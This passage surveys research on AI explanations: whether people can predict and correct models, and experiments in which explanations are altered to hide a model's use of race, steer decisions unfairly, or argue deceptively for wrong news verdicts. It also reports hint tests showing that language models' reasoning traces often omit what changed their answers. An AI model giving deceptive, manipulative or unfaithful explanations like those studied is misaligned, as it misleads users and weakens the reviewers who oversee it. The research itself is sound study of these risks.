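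The medical experiments measured success differently. The physicians and radiologists could notice an error and still score zero, whereas in the yes-or-no mole task, rejecting a wrong answer meant giving the right one. Khanna's measure was more sensitive because the students reported probabilities. A student whose confidence in a wrong diagnosis rose from 60% to 70% would be scored as less accurate, even if she would tell the patient the same thing. None of the medical experiments tracked what happened to patients, so a harmless mix-up between two rashes could count as much as a missed cancer.

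## Studies of whether explanations help people understand and correct a system

A doctor who rejects an AI system's wrong diagnosis protects one patient, but the system may make the same mistake with the next one. To prevent that, someone has to understand how the system works and change it. Researchers test whether people can do this by asking them to predict what a system will do with a new case, notice that it relies on a bad reason, or repair it.

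### Predicting what a model will do

In a prediction test, people see a case and guess the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A loan officer who understands a lending model should be able to predict when it will reject an applicant, even if she would approve the loan herself.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from what people saw.

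In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were significantly better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst, so showing the whole model helped only when the model was very simple.

Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it well. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions, but those who saw the two-feature formula stayed no closer to them than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. People who saw the formula could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than people who didn't see it. A second experiment, with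 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results.

The later experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the apartment. When participants estimated every price before they saw the model, those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a note pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The evidence on correcting mistakes comes from only two unusual apartments, one of them invented, but the samples were large and the main results held up when repeated.

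People can't read a neural network as a formula, so they have to predict its outputs from partial explanations. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted whether one network would label a film review positive or negative, and whether another would predict that a person earned more than $50,000.

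Hase and Bansal used two tests to measure whether explanations helped students predict a model's output. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new cases, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case with the model's output and predicted what the model would do with an edited version of it, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Hase and Bansal never explained the cases that students had to predict, because some explanations reveal the output. They also chose cases so that the model was wrong half the time, so students couldn't succeed by simply giving the correct answer to each case.

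Most of the explanations had no clear effect. LIME, which lists the features that counted most, raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 percentage points, from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar past case raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. But the paper reports 20 overlapping comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach significance by chance. The margins of error were also nearly as large as the gains, so both results need repeating.

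A list of word weights can be a poor guide to how a model will label new cases. In one example, the model labeled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. LIME gave each of its five listed words a tiny weight, which suggested that no single word mattered much. But changing three of those words flipped the label to negative. After students had seen explanations, only 7 of their 13 predictions for this case were right.

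The students couldn't tell which explanations were helping them. A combination of four methods received some of the highest ratings but produced no clear improvement. Higher ratings also weren't associated with more accurate predictions, although the study was too small to rule out a modest link.

For language models, *ALMANACS* (2023) automates the test by having a second language model make the predictions. The yes-or-no questions in the test differ from those in the explained examples, so that the predictor can't just copy the answers to similar questions. This makes testing much cheaper. However, *ALMANACS* acknowledges that if a model usually answers correctly, an explanation that gives good reasons for the correct answer could help someone predict the model even if its writer knew nothing about how the model works.

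### Turning charts into stories

People might predict a model better if its explanation were written in prose. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 turn tables of SHAP values into short narrative explanations. In one survey, 68 people played the part of a bank employee and answered each of four kinds of question about a credit model twice, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

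| Question | Correct with narrative | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the model's reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would changing two features affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| What credit decision would you make? (correct = same as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The 50-point difference on the first question is less impressive than it looks because the prompt told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary, so readers who had to choose a summary had already seen one. The 16-point gain on the second question is more interesting because that question actually tests prediction. Its *p*-value was .029 on a one-sided test, which would be about .058 on the usual two-sided test. The narratives clearly made the charts easier to read, and they may have helped people predict the model.

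The narratives also contained mistakes. One sample narrative places a rejected applicant "in their own house", though the data show that he rents, and describes savings of less than 100 Deutsche Mark as "significant". The prompt had called for a plausible, fluent story. In a separate survey, lay readers found the narratives convincing 93.2% of the time, but five data scientists objected that the narratives made assumptions that might be wrong.

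*How good is my story?* (2024) proposes having a second language model extract the claims from a narrative and compare them with the SHAP table. This should catch a narrative that describes a rented home as an owned one, but it can't check claims that go beyond the table. For example, another of Martens's narratives suggests that a student's poor health could be making it hard to focus. The table contains the health score and its weight, but nothing about concentration.

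*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) still generates narratives in much the same way and credits Martens and colleagues with improving comprehension for both lay users and domain experts. This overstates the result, because only lay people took the comprehension test, and the 2023 paper lists the lack of domain experts as a limitation.

### Noticing that a model relies on the wrong cue

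A model can be accurate in testing and still rely on something irrelevant, like the classifier that identified atheists by the word "Posting". Explanations ought to be especially useful in such cases, because the model's answers alone may not reveal the problem.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test in which 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Median ratings were 3 or 4 for a normal model and 2 or 3 for one that had learned to use the background. Most testers noticed that the second model's heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, mainly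 because its predictions looked wrong. This is a poor result for heatmaps, since people can reject a model for obviously wrong predictions without an explanation.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to judge age from hand X-rays in which a hospital's tag appeared only on images from the pre-puberty age group, so that the models learned to use the tag. Heatmaps highlighted the tag on X-rays that had it, but gave little sign that anything was wrong on X-rays that didn't. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't use it, which could lead an engineer to reject a good model.

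The 2022 study then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some of them were warned about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely".

| Shown with the predictions | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
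| Nothing | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. A concept score measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that someone has named, such as "hospital tag". These scores work well for testing a suspected cue, but they can't reveal one that nobody has thought to name.

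Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations was effective without a warning, which seems slightly too harsh. Even without a warning, the median rating of the faulty model was a point lower with each kind of explanation than with none, and they mark these results as significant. The explanations seem to have made people unsure. That could be useful if it leads a reviewer to run more tests, but it won't prevent much harm if she approves the model anyway.

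*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. A person would still have to notice the evidence in the explanation.

In real work, the reviewer also has to find a case where the fault shows. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that studies can create unrealistic expectations if they show people only cases containing the fault. Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry a misleading tag. A reviewer who checks 20 random X-rays has a 33% chance of seeing at least one tag, and would need to check about 149 to have a 95% chance.

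### Finding errors in reasoning traces

People may be able to find the step that went wrong by reading a language model's reasoning trace. Whether the trace shows how the model actually produced its answer is a separate question. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how the format of a trace affects people's search for the faulty step.

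In one study, researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering, and displayed its work in six formats. They kept only the problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then planted a single error, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise, in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited from university classes looked for the error or reported that there was none.

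| Format | Chose it as their favourite (of 50) | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 11 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Step-by-step trace with an agreement score | 0 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 13 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 11 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template applied to the problem | 7 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

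(The agreement score shows how often the model reached the same answer when it solved the problem several times.)

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer the more structured formats but check plain traces better. The evidence on checking is fairly good. People located nearly all the planted errors in plain traces but little more than half in traces that began with a plan, a difference hard to attribute to chance. The evidence on preferences is much weaker, because the plan format received only two more votes than the plain trace.

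The false-alarm figures are also uncertain. Each person searched for errors in only one problem, so there were at most 50 judgements per format, split between correct and faulty traces. If about half of those traces were correct, the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to roughly three false alarms. The mix of problems also differed between formats, because the researchers planted factual errors in only two of the formats.

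People's impressions were partly right. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the format that made errors easiest to locate, and they located 90.5% of the errors in it. The plan format is more worrying because people missed far more errors in it than in plain traces, yet said they would rely on its reasoning almost as much, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5 compared with 4.04. Plans may make wrong steps harder to see even when they look well organised.

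### Correcting the model through its explanation

When someone finds a bad reason, the next step is to remove it from the model. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, an early system for doing this. It sorted messages into folders, such as hockey and baseball, and showed which words had led it to choose a folder. Users could add words, remove them or change how much they counted, and the system updated its predictions straight away.

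EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder by multiplying the folder's share of all messages by the probability of each word in that folder:

*P*(folder | message) ∝ *P*(folder) × *P*(word 1 | folder) × *P*(word 2 | folder) × …

Suppose the two folders are the same size and a message contains "stanley", which is 10 times as common in hockey messages, and "tiger", which is 20 times as common in baseball messages. The odds are 2 to 1 for baseball. If the message is really about hockey, the user can reduce the importance of "tiger" so that it favours baseball by only 5 to 1. This changes the odds to 2 to 1 for hockey, and the new setting also applies to every later message that contains "tiger".

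Users who can't edit the system's word list can correct it only by moving messages to the right folder. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who moves an email about hockey from her colleague Bob into a sports folder. The move doesn't show whether her reason was hockey or Bob, and she may need weeks of further messages to make that clear. Editing the word list lets her specify the reason directly.

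In an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues, people who used EluciDebug understood the system 52% better than people who used a traditional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. But the explanation was unusually good, because EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, which is simple enough for a screen to show nearly everything that affects a prediction. They also made every change reversible, since users can easily make a classifier worse.

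Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, extended the idea to neural networks, whose workings a person can't edit directly. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a prediction about a case.
2. An explanation shows which parts of the input counted most.
3. The user corrects a wrong prediction. If the prediction is right but the reason is wrong, she marks the parts that shouldn't have counted.
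4. The system turns her marks into training material and retrains the model.

There are two ways to carry out the last step. The system can make copies of the case in which the marked parts change at random while the label stays the same, which teaches the model that those parts carry no information. Or it can add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise, which becomes roughly

error in the answers + *λ* × (influence of the marked parts)²,

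where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

Schramowski and colleagues first tried this on pictures of clothing with planted pixels that revealed the correct answer in training but misled the model in the test. Without corrections, the model got 97% right in training and 48% in the test. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised the test score to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%.

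The researchers then used the method on a real scientific problem, recognising diseased sugar beet leaves. A network that used images taken at many wavelengths was 99% accurate, but the explanations showed that it relied on the nutrient gel around the leaf. After correction, its accuracy fell to 95%. To test how well each version could judge the leaf itself, the researchers replaced the background with a uniform average. With one kind of average, the original network scored 50%, no better than guessing, and the corrected one scored 82%. With another, the scores were 81% and 87%.

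The repaired network scored lower on the standard test because the gel did predict disease in that collection of images. A laboratory that compared only those scores would keep the faulty network. On ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the researchers couldn't completely stop the network from using the background. In a separate test on everyday photographs, correcting a model that recognised horses by a source tag in the corner lowered its accuracy from 78% to 73%.

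In the clothing test, a program simulated the user and correctly marked every misleading pixel. The 85% result therefore shows that retraining works when the feedback is perfect. Adebayo's studies suggest that people would often fail to give such feedback, especially about a cue they didn't suspect.

Explanations in words might make the user's part easier, since a named concept is probably easier to judge than a patch of colour on a heatmap. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) works with models that first identify named concepts in an image and then base their prediction on them. Users mark the concepts that shouldn't matter. However, the paper's user study consisted of only six sessions with computer science graduate students.

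None of these methods carries over easily to a language model's reasoning trace. A user who points out a wrong step may get a better answer in that conversation, but the correction doesn't normally retrain the model, so the same error can come back in the next conversation.

### Learning bad methods from right answers

Explanations also change the people who read them. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. In the study, 160 participants identified the architectural styles of buildings. One group had no help, one had only the AI's advice, one had advice with correct explanations, and one had advice with incorrect explanations.

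When everyone later did the task without the AI, people who had seen incorrect explanations performed significantly worse, and they also reasoned worse when describing how they told the styles apart. The incorrect explanations also reduced accuracy while people still had the AI's help, even though the AI's advice was correct.

An organisation that checks only whether the AI's advice is right will miss this kind of harm as its staff gradually learn bad rules. Those staff may then be less able to catch the AI's errors. Professionals may not filter out bad reasoning either, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation contained errors as when it did not.

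The damage may be smaller for people who know the subject. Spitzer and colleagues chose a task that required no prior knowledge, and someone who already knew what a Gothic window looks like would be harder to mislead. An online experiment also can't show whether people would still use the bad rules months later.

The best evidence that explanations improve understanding comes from very simple models, where people can see the whole formula or most of what drives a prediction. There is also good evidence that retraining can remove a bad reason from a model once somebody has correctly marked it as bad. The evidence is weakest on whether people looking at an explanation of a complicated model can notice a fault that nobody has pointed out, which they must do before they can mark it.

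## Experiments with explanations altered to steer decisions

Reviewers often miss a fault in a model when nobody has told them what to look for, and a vendor could exploit this by designing explanations that hide the fault. Researchers have tested several ways to do this: choosing which reasons an explanation may mention, changing its content so that it no longer matches the model or the facts, and making its tone more persuasive.

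The evidence that altered explanations can steer people is strongest for changes to content, which shifted decisions and beliefs in experiments with hundreds of participants. Selecting which reasons to give had the largest effect, but the main study of it had only 41 participants. A more persuasive tone has made little measurable difference so far.

### Leaving out race and gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) studied explanations that summarise a whole model as a short list of if-then rules. Such a summary is often judged by its fidelity, the share of cases where the rules give the same output as the model. Fidelity is weaker than faithfulness because two sets of rules can give the same outputs for different reasons.

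A summary of a model can provably have perfect fidelity and still hide what the model uses. The proof relies on two features that always go together. Suppose that all the Black applicants in a town live in the north, all the white applicants live in the south, and a model refuses every Black applicant and accepts every white one. The rule "refuse applicants from the north" matches all of the model's decisions without mentioning race. A reviewer would find a disagreement only by testing a case that isn't in the data, such as a white applicant from the north, whom the model would accept even though the rule says to refuse.

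Real features rarely overlap so neatly, so a second theorem covers approximate matches. It shows that some summary without race or gender disagrees with the model in at most

*e* + 2*r* + *a*

of cases. Here *e* is how often the best unrestricted summary disagrees with the model, and *r* is how often a substitute model without race or gender disagrees with the original. The last term, *a*, is what a summary of the substitute loses by leaving race and gender out, which should be little, since the substitute doesn't use them. (The *r* counts twice because the proof crosses from the original model to the substitute and back.) If these are 1%, 2% and 1%, there is a summary that hides race and gender and still matches the model at least 94% of the time.

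To test whether such summaries fool people, Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant should count in a bail decision. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted earlier time in jail and past failures to appear in court to count. The researchers then built a bail model that used race and gender but ignored the jail and court record. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three summaries, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

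| Shown to the student | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Of the students who saw the most misleading summary, 88% (probably eight of nine) trusted the model, compared with 9.1% (one of 11) of those who saw its actual rules. The first group was therefore 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that ratio is very imprecise because the groups were so small. If one more person who saw the actual rules had trusted the model, the ratio would have been 4.9. The effect is still almost certainly real, because a gap that wide would arise by chance only about once in 1,000 studies of this size.

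The comparison between the summaries is more informative than the ratio. Adding the jail and court record did not increase trust while race and gender were still on the list, and removing race and gender without replacing them was enough to gain most students' trust. The students' written reasons were consistent with this. The researchers had warned everyone that the summaries showed correlations, not causes. The warning doesn't seem to have helped much, perhaps because it takes some thought to see that a rule about paying rent could be a proxy for race.

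Lakkaraju and Bastani call the students domain experts, but only 16 of the 47 claimed in-depth knowledge of bail decisions. The students also answered one hypothetical question and did not judge any defendants. The study therefore shows that selected reasons can lead people to approve a bad model, but not that they would lead a judge to accept the model's advice about a particular person. Approval of a bad model may be the more serious harm, because an official who approves a model for use might never look at its individual decisions.

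Six other students from the same pool could query the model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted it. Six people are far too few to establish that interactive querying is a remedy, but the result makes sense because a question about race brings race back into the explanation. Interactive querying also requires a provider willing to allow it.

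### Weights chosen to produce a decision

Lakkaraju and Bastani asked people what they wanted to see, whereas Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, trained a model on people's behaviour. They had 272 people make decisions in four tasks with AI advice and a feature-based explanation. They then trained a small neural network on those decisions to predict what a person would decide after seeing a given case, piece of advice and explanation. Its predictions were right between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. Li and Yin used the network to find feature weights that should push new people towards a chosen decision.

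This method needed no access to the AI model that gave the advice, so the altered weights did not reflect how that model worked. They only had to favour the AI's recommendation on balance. An explanation can do this and still encourage people to reject the advice, presumably by making the case for it look weak. For example, a loan officer might well override a rejection if the bars against the applicant were barely longer than the bars in favour.

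Li and Yin chose targets that would make decisions unfair to one group. Among 913 people, they compared those who saw the altered weights with those who saw ordinary LIME or SHAP weights. Everyone in a task saw the same cases and the same AI predictions.

| Question | Target decision | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | Yes for men, no for women | Less fair on false positives (*p* < .05) |
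| Will this defendant reoffend? | Yes if Black, no if white | Less fair on false positives (*p* < .05) |
| Is this text biased? | Yes if it leans Democratic, no if Republican | Less fair on false negatives (*p* < .01) |
| Is this text toxic? | Yes if it targets white people, no if Black people | Weak sign of less fairness on false positives (*p* < .1) |

The false-positive measure is the gap between two groups' rates of wrong "yes" decisions. For example, if people wrongly predict that 40% of the Black defendants who do not reoffend will do so, and 30% of the white ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. The false-negative measure is the same gap for wrong "no" decisions.

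In three of the four tasks, the altered weights made decisions significantly less fair on one of the two measures, but not on both. Chance would rarely produce three significant results out of eight. The significance levels don't show how large the harm was, so the experiment is better evidence that this kind of steering works than of how much harm it would do.

People didn't seem to notice the alterations. Their ratings of the altered explanations for transparency, usefulness, ease of understanding and several other qualities did not differ significantly from ratings of the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the alterations. They are probably right, but they inferred this from the ratings and didn't ask participants whether they suspected tampering. Each participant also saw only one type of explanation. Without a genuine version for comparison, people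 shown an altered bar chart probably couldn't have told that marital status should have had a weight of 0.1 and not 0.3.

The same technique can also improve decisions. Li and Yin used an existing statistical method to combine people's independent judgements with the AI's recommendations, which generally gave better answers than either source alone. They then altered the weights to steer new participants towards the combined answer. Compared with LIME and SHAP, accuracy rose significantly in the income, reoffending and bias tasks, but didn't change significantly in the toxicity task, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. Ratings again showed no sign that people noticed the alterations. Li and Yin separately recruited the people who saw these alterations, so this group may have differed from the comparison groups in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

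Invented weights led to better decisions than genuine attempts to describe the model, which challenges the view that explanations help by describing it. But the improvement came from the combined answer, and the weights only got people to choose it. When the combined answer is wrong, the same weights will steer people into the error and give them no real reasons to check it against. An organisation that already has a better answer than the AI's could show people that answer.

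This kind of steering doesn't require much data. The network for the toxicity task learned from about 630 decisions, 15 from each of 42 people. Software that records whenever a loan officer accepts or overrides its advice could quickly collect that many, which is why Li and Yin want companies to protect such records. Steering might also happen without a vendor intending it, since a system trained on people's approval could learn to be persuasive.

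### False arguments about news headlines

Someone who alters a written explanation can invent facts as well as weights. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the other also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. About half of the verdicts were wrong. (The team's earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it includes people who rated trivia statements.)

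The table gives the average ratings implied by the paper's statistical model.

| Shown to the participant | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3.62 | 1.68 |
| Correct label and honest explanation | 3.77 | 1.61 |
| Wrong label | 2.61 | 2.39 |
| Wrong label and deceptive explanation | 2.36 | 2.64 |

The wrong label accounted for most of the effect. Compared with a correct label, it lowered belief in true headlines by about 1 point and raised belief in false headlines by 0.7. The deceptive explanation shifted each a further quarter of a point in the same direction. This reversed people's judgement, so they found false headlines more believable than true ones, although both averages were still on the doubtful side of the scale.

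Danry and colleagues report larger figures for what deceptive explanations added, 0.32 for false headlines and 0.72 for true ones. The 0.32 is the difference between the effects of deceptive and honest explanations, and the 0.72 combines the corresponding differences for true and false headlines. Both figures are statistically significant, but the quarter-point figure better measures how much worse off a reader is with a deceptive explanation than with a wrong label alone.

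Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest explanations did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may share the novelty and emotional pull that help false news spread. Another possibility is that people already leaned towards the right answer, which left deceptive explanations much more room to change their ratings than honest ones had. Someone who rates a true headline 4, for example, can go up by only one point but down by three. The researchers didn't preregister this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare labels.

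The trivia results are another reason for caution, because they show that the added effect of a deceptive explanation appeared for only one of the two kinds of statement in the same experiment. When another 610 people rated trivia statements such as "The black box in a plane is black", deceptive explanations did not significantly add to the effect of a wrong label. The label alone moved these ratings by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Perhaps people had so little information that they deferred to the AI's verdict whether or not it came with a reason.

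People did pay some attention to logic. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was right. In one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation was invalid because it described a national bus tour with a different name, which wouldn't prove the headline even if the tour were real. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (*p* = .02). For true headlines, validity made no clear difference.

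This counts against the idea that people accept any reason at all, as the copier experiment seemed to suggest. But noticing bad logic doesn't protect people from a valid argument with false premises, because they need outside facts to catch the false premises. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. This doesn't contradict the evidence that real knowledge helps, since self-rated knowledge isn't the same as expertise.

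GPT-3 wrote several explanations for each headline, and the researchers chose from them, as a propagandist might. Current models write far better prose, so their explanations would probably need less selection. The experiment also measured beliefs right after people read the explanation, so it can't show whether the effect lasts or whether anyone would act on it.

### Trust in well-defended wrong answers

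In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) report that people trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones when both came with polished explanations. In their experiment, 205 people each saw 40 answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, and 30 of the answers were wrong. The language model Llama 3.3 explained every answer, and people rated their trust from 1 to 7.

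| Ratings included | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based mainly on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Based mainly on the person's own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |

The near-tie in the top row covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they based on the explanation. This filter makes people look more gullible than they were. Someone who knows an answer is wrong will usually say they relied on their own knowledge, so the filter removes many of the cases where people caught the error. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points lower for wrong answers, a modest but clear difference.

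The results for hard questions and medicine are more worrying because people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. This pattern fits the verification argument, since a reader can check a step in a mathematical argument but has to look up a claim about a drug trial. The differences may be less certain than they seem, though, because this part of the analysis treats about 8,200 ratings as independent even though each person gave 40.

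People were also slow to become suspicious. Three-quarters of the answers were wrong, but average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start of the session to 4.5 at the end. Trust fell further after people gave several low ratings in a row, which suggests that those who noticed errors became warier.

Fan and colleagues treat high trust in a wrong answer as a successful attack. But participants only rated how much they trusted each answer and didn't have to make a decision themselves, so the experiment didn't measure whether they would rely on it. Every wrong answer they saw also came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations and how much people would have given to any answer from an AI.

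### More persuasive wording

AI-written text can persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) that one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point.

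*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether more persuasive explanations increase agreement with an AI. Its 320 participants predicted either whether a person had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Each made 20 decisions with help from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only the model's prediction, while the other groups also saw a narrative explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Unlike Danry's deceptive explanations, these all argued for the prediction the model had actually made.

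The researchers had predicted that more persuasive wording would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* = .03). The increase with persuasive explanations was only marginally significant, and reliance tapered off with the extreme version. Whether people saw a narrative explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than how persuasively it was worded.

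The extreme explanations were probably too exaggerated for most readers. One described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". People also took longer to decide after reading these explanations. Subtler persuasion might have worked better, but the ordinary persuasive version, which wasn't absurd, didn't outperform the neutral one either.

Fan and colleagues found something similar when they varied the style of their explanations. People generally trusted a neutral tone more than flattery or emotional appeals, and trusted explanations more when they included citations or statistics. Citations add content as well as affecting tone, and a reader could in principle check them. The study's ranking of the most persuasive combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout deserves less confidence. There were 126 possible combinations, with roughly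 50 ratings of wrong answers for each, so some would rank near the top by luck.

Tone can still matter in other ways. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became less confident in an answer when its wording expressed doubt. A vendor could probably raise confidence by removing honest signs of uncertainty, which would be easier to overlook than a sales pitch.

Although accuracy didn't change, an exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance on explained advice came from cases where the AI was wrong. People who saw only the AI's prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Everyone found out after each decision whether they had been right, which Berger and colleagues thought might make explanations useful. But twenty decisions may be too few to learn from, and the researchers didn't randomly withhold the feedback to test its effect.

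If these results hold up, a vendor who wants agreement would do better with calm, neutral prose than with flowery language. An honest vendor would probably write the same way, so a reviewer can't tell the two apart by tone and has to check the reasons against the case or the model.

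## Tests of whether explanations report what drove the model's answer

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change something that affects the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. If a language model rejects a loan applicant but approves the same application with the gender changed, gender affected the decision, and an explanation that mentions only income is unfaithful.

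### Planting a hint

The most common version of this test plants a hint in a question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 498 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects:

1. The model answers a question with no hint. Suppose it picks A.
2. The researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor, an expert in the subject, believes the answer is C. In fact, C is wrong.
3. If the model now picks C, the hint counts as having influenced it. If it stays with A or moves to B or D, the case drops out.
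4. Another language model reads the reasoning trace and judges whether it credits the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by the hint whose traces cite the hint as a reason. If the hint changes 40 answers and 10 of their traces cite the professor as a reason, the rate is 25%. The other 30 traces might give a scientific argument for C, which a reader could easily mistake for independent support.

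Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Suggested answers and similar cues influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned those cues. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, and people tend to trust longer explanations.

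Those models are now old. Young tested 12 more recent or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Their rates averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended heavily on the type of hint, but larger models did not have clearly higher rates.

| Hint | Influenced answers | Trace credits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
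| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The higher average doesn't show that traces have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly double its rate in Anthropic's, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young's main method checked whether the trace relied on the hint, while a second method accepted many traces that only mentioned it. For the professor hint, the main method gave a rate of 53.9% and the second gave 97.3%.

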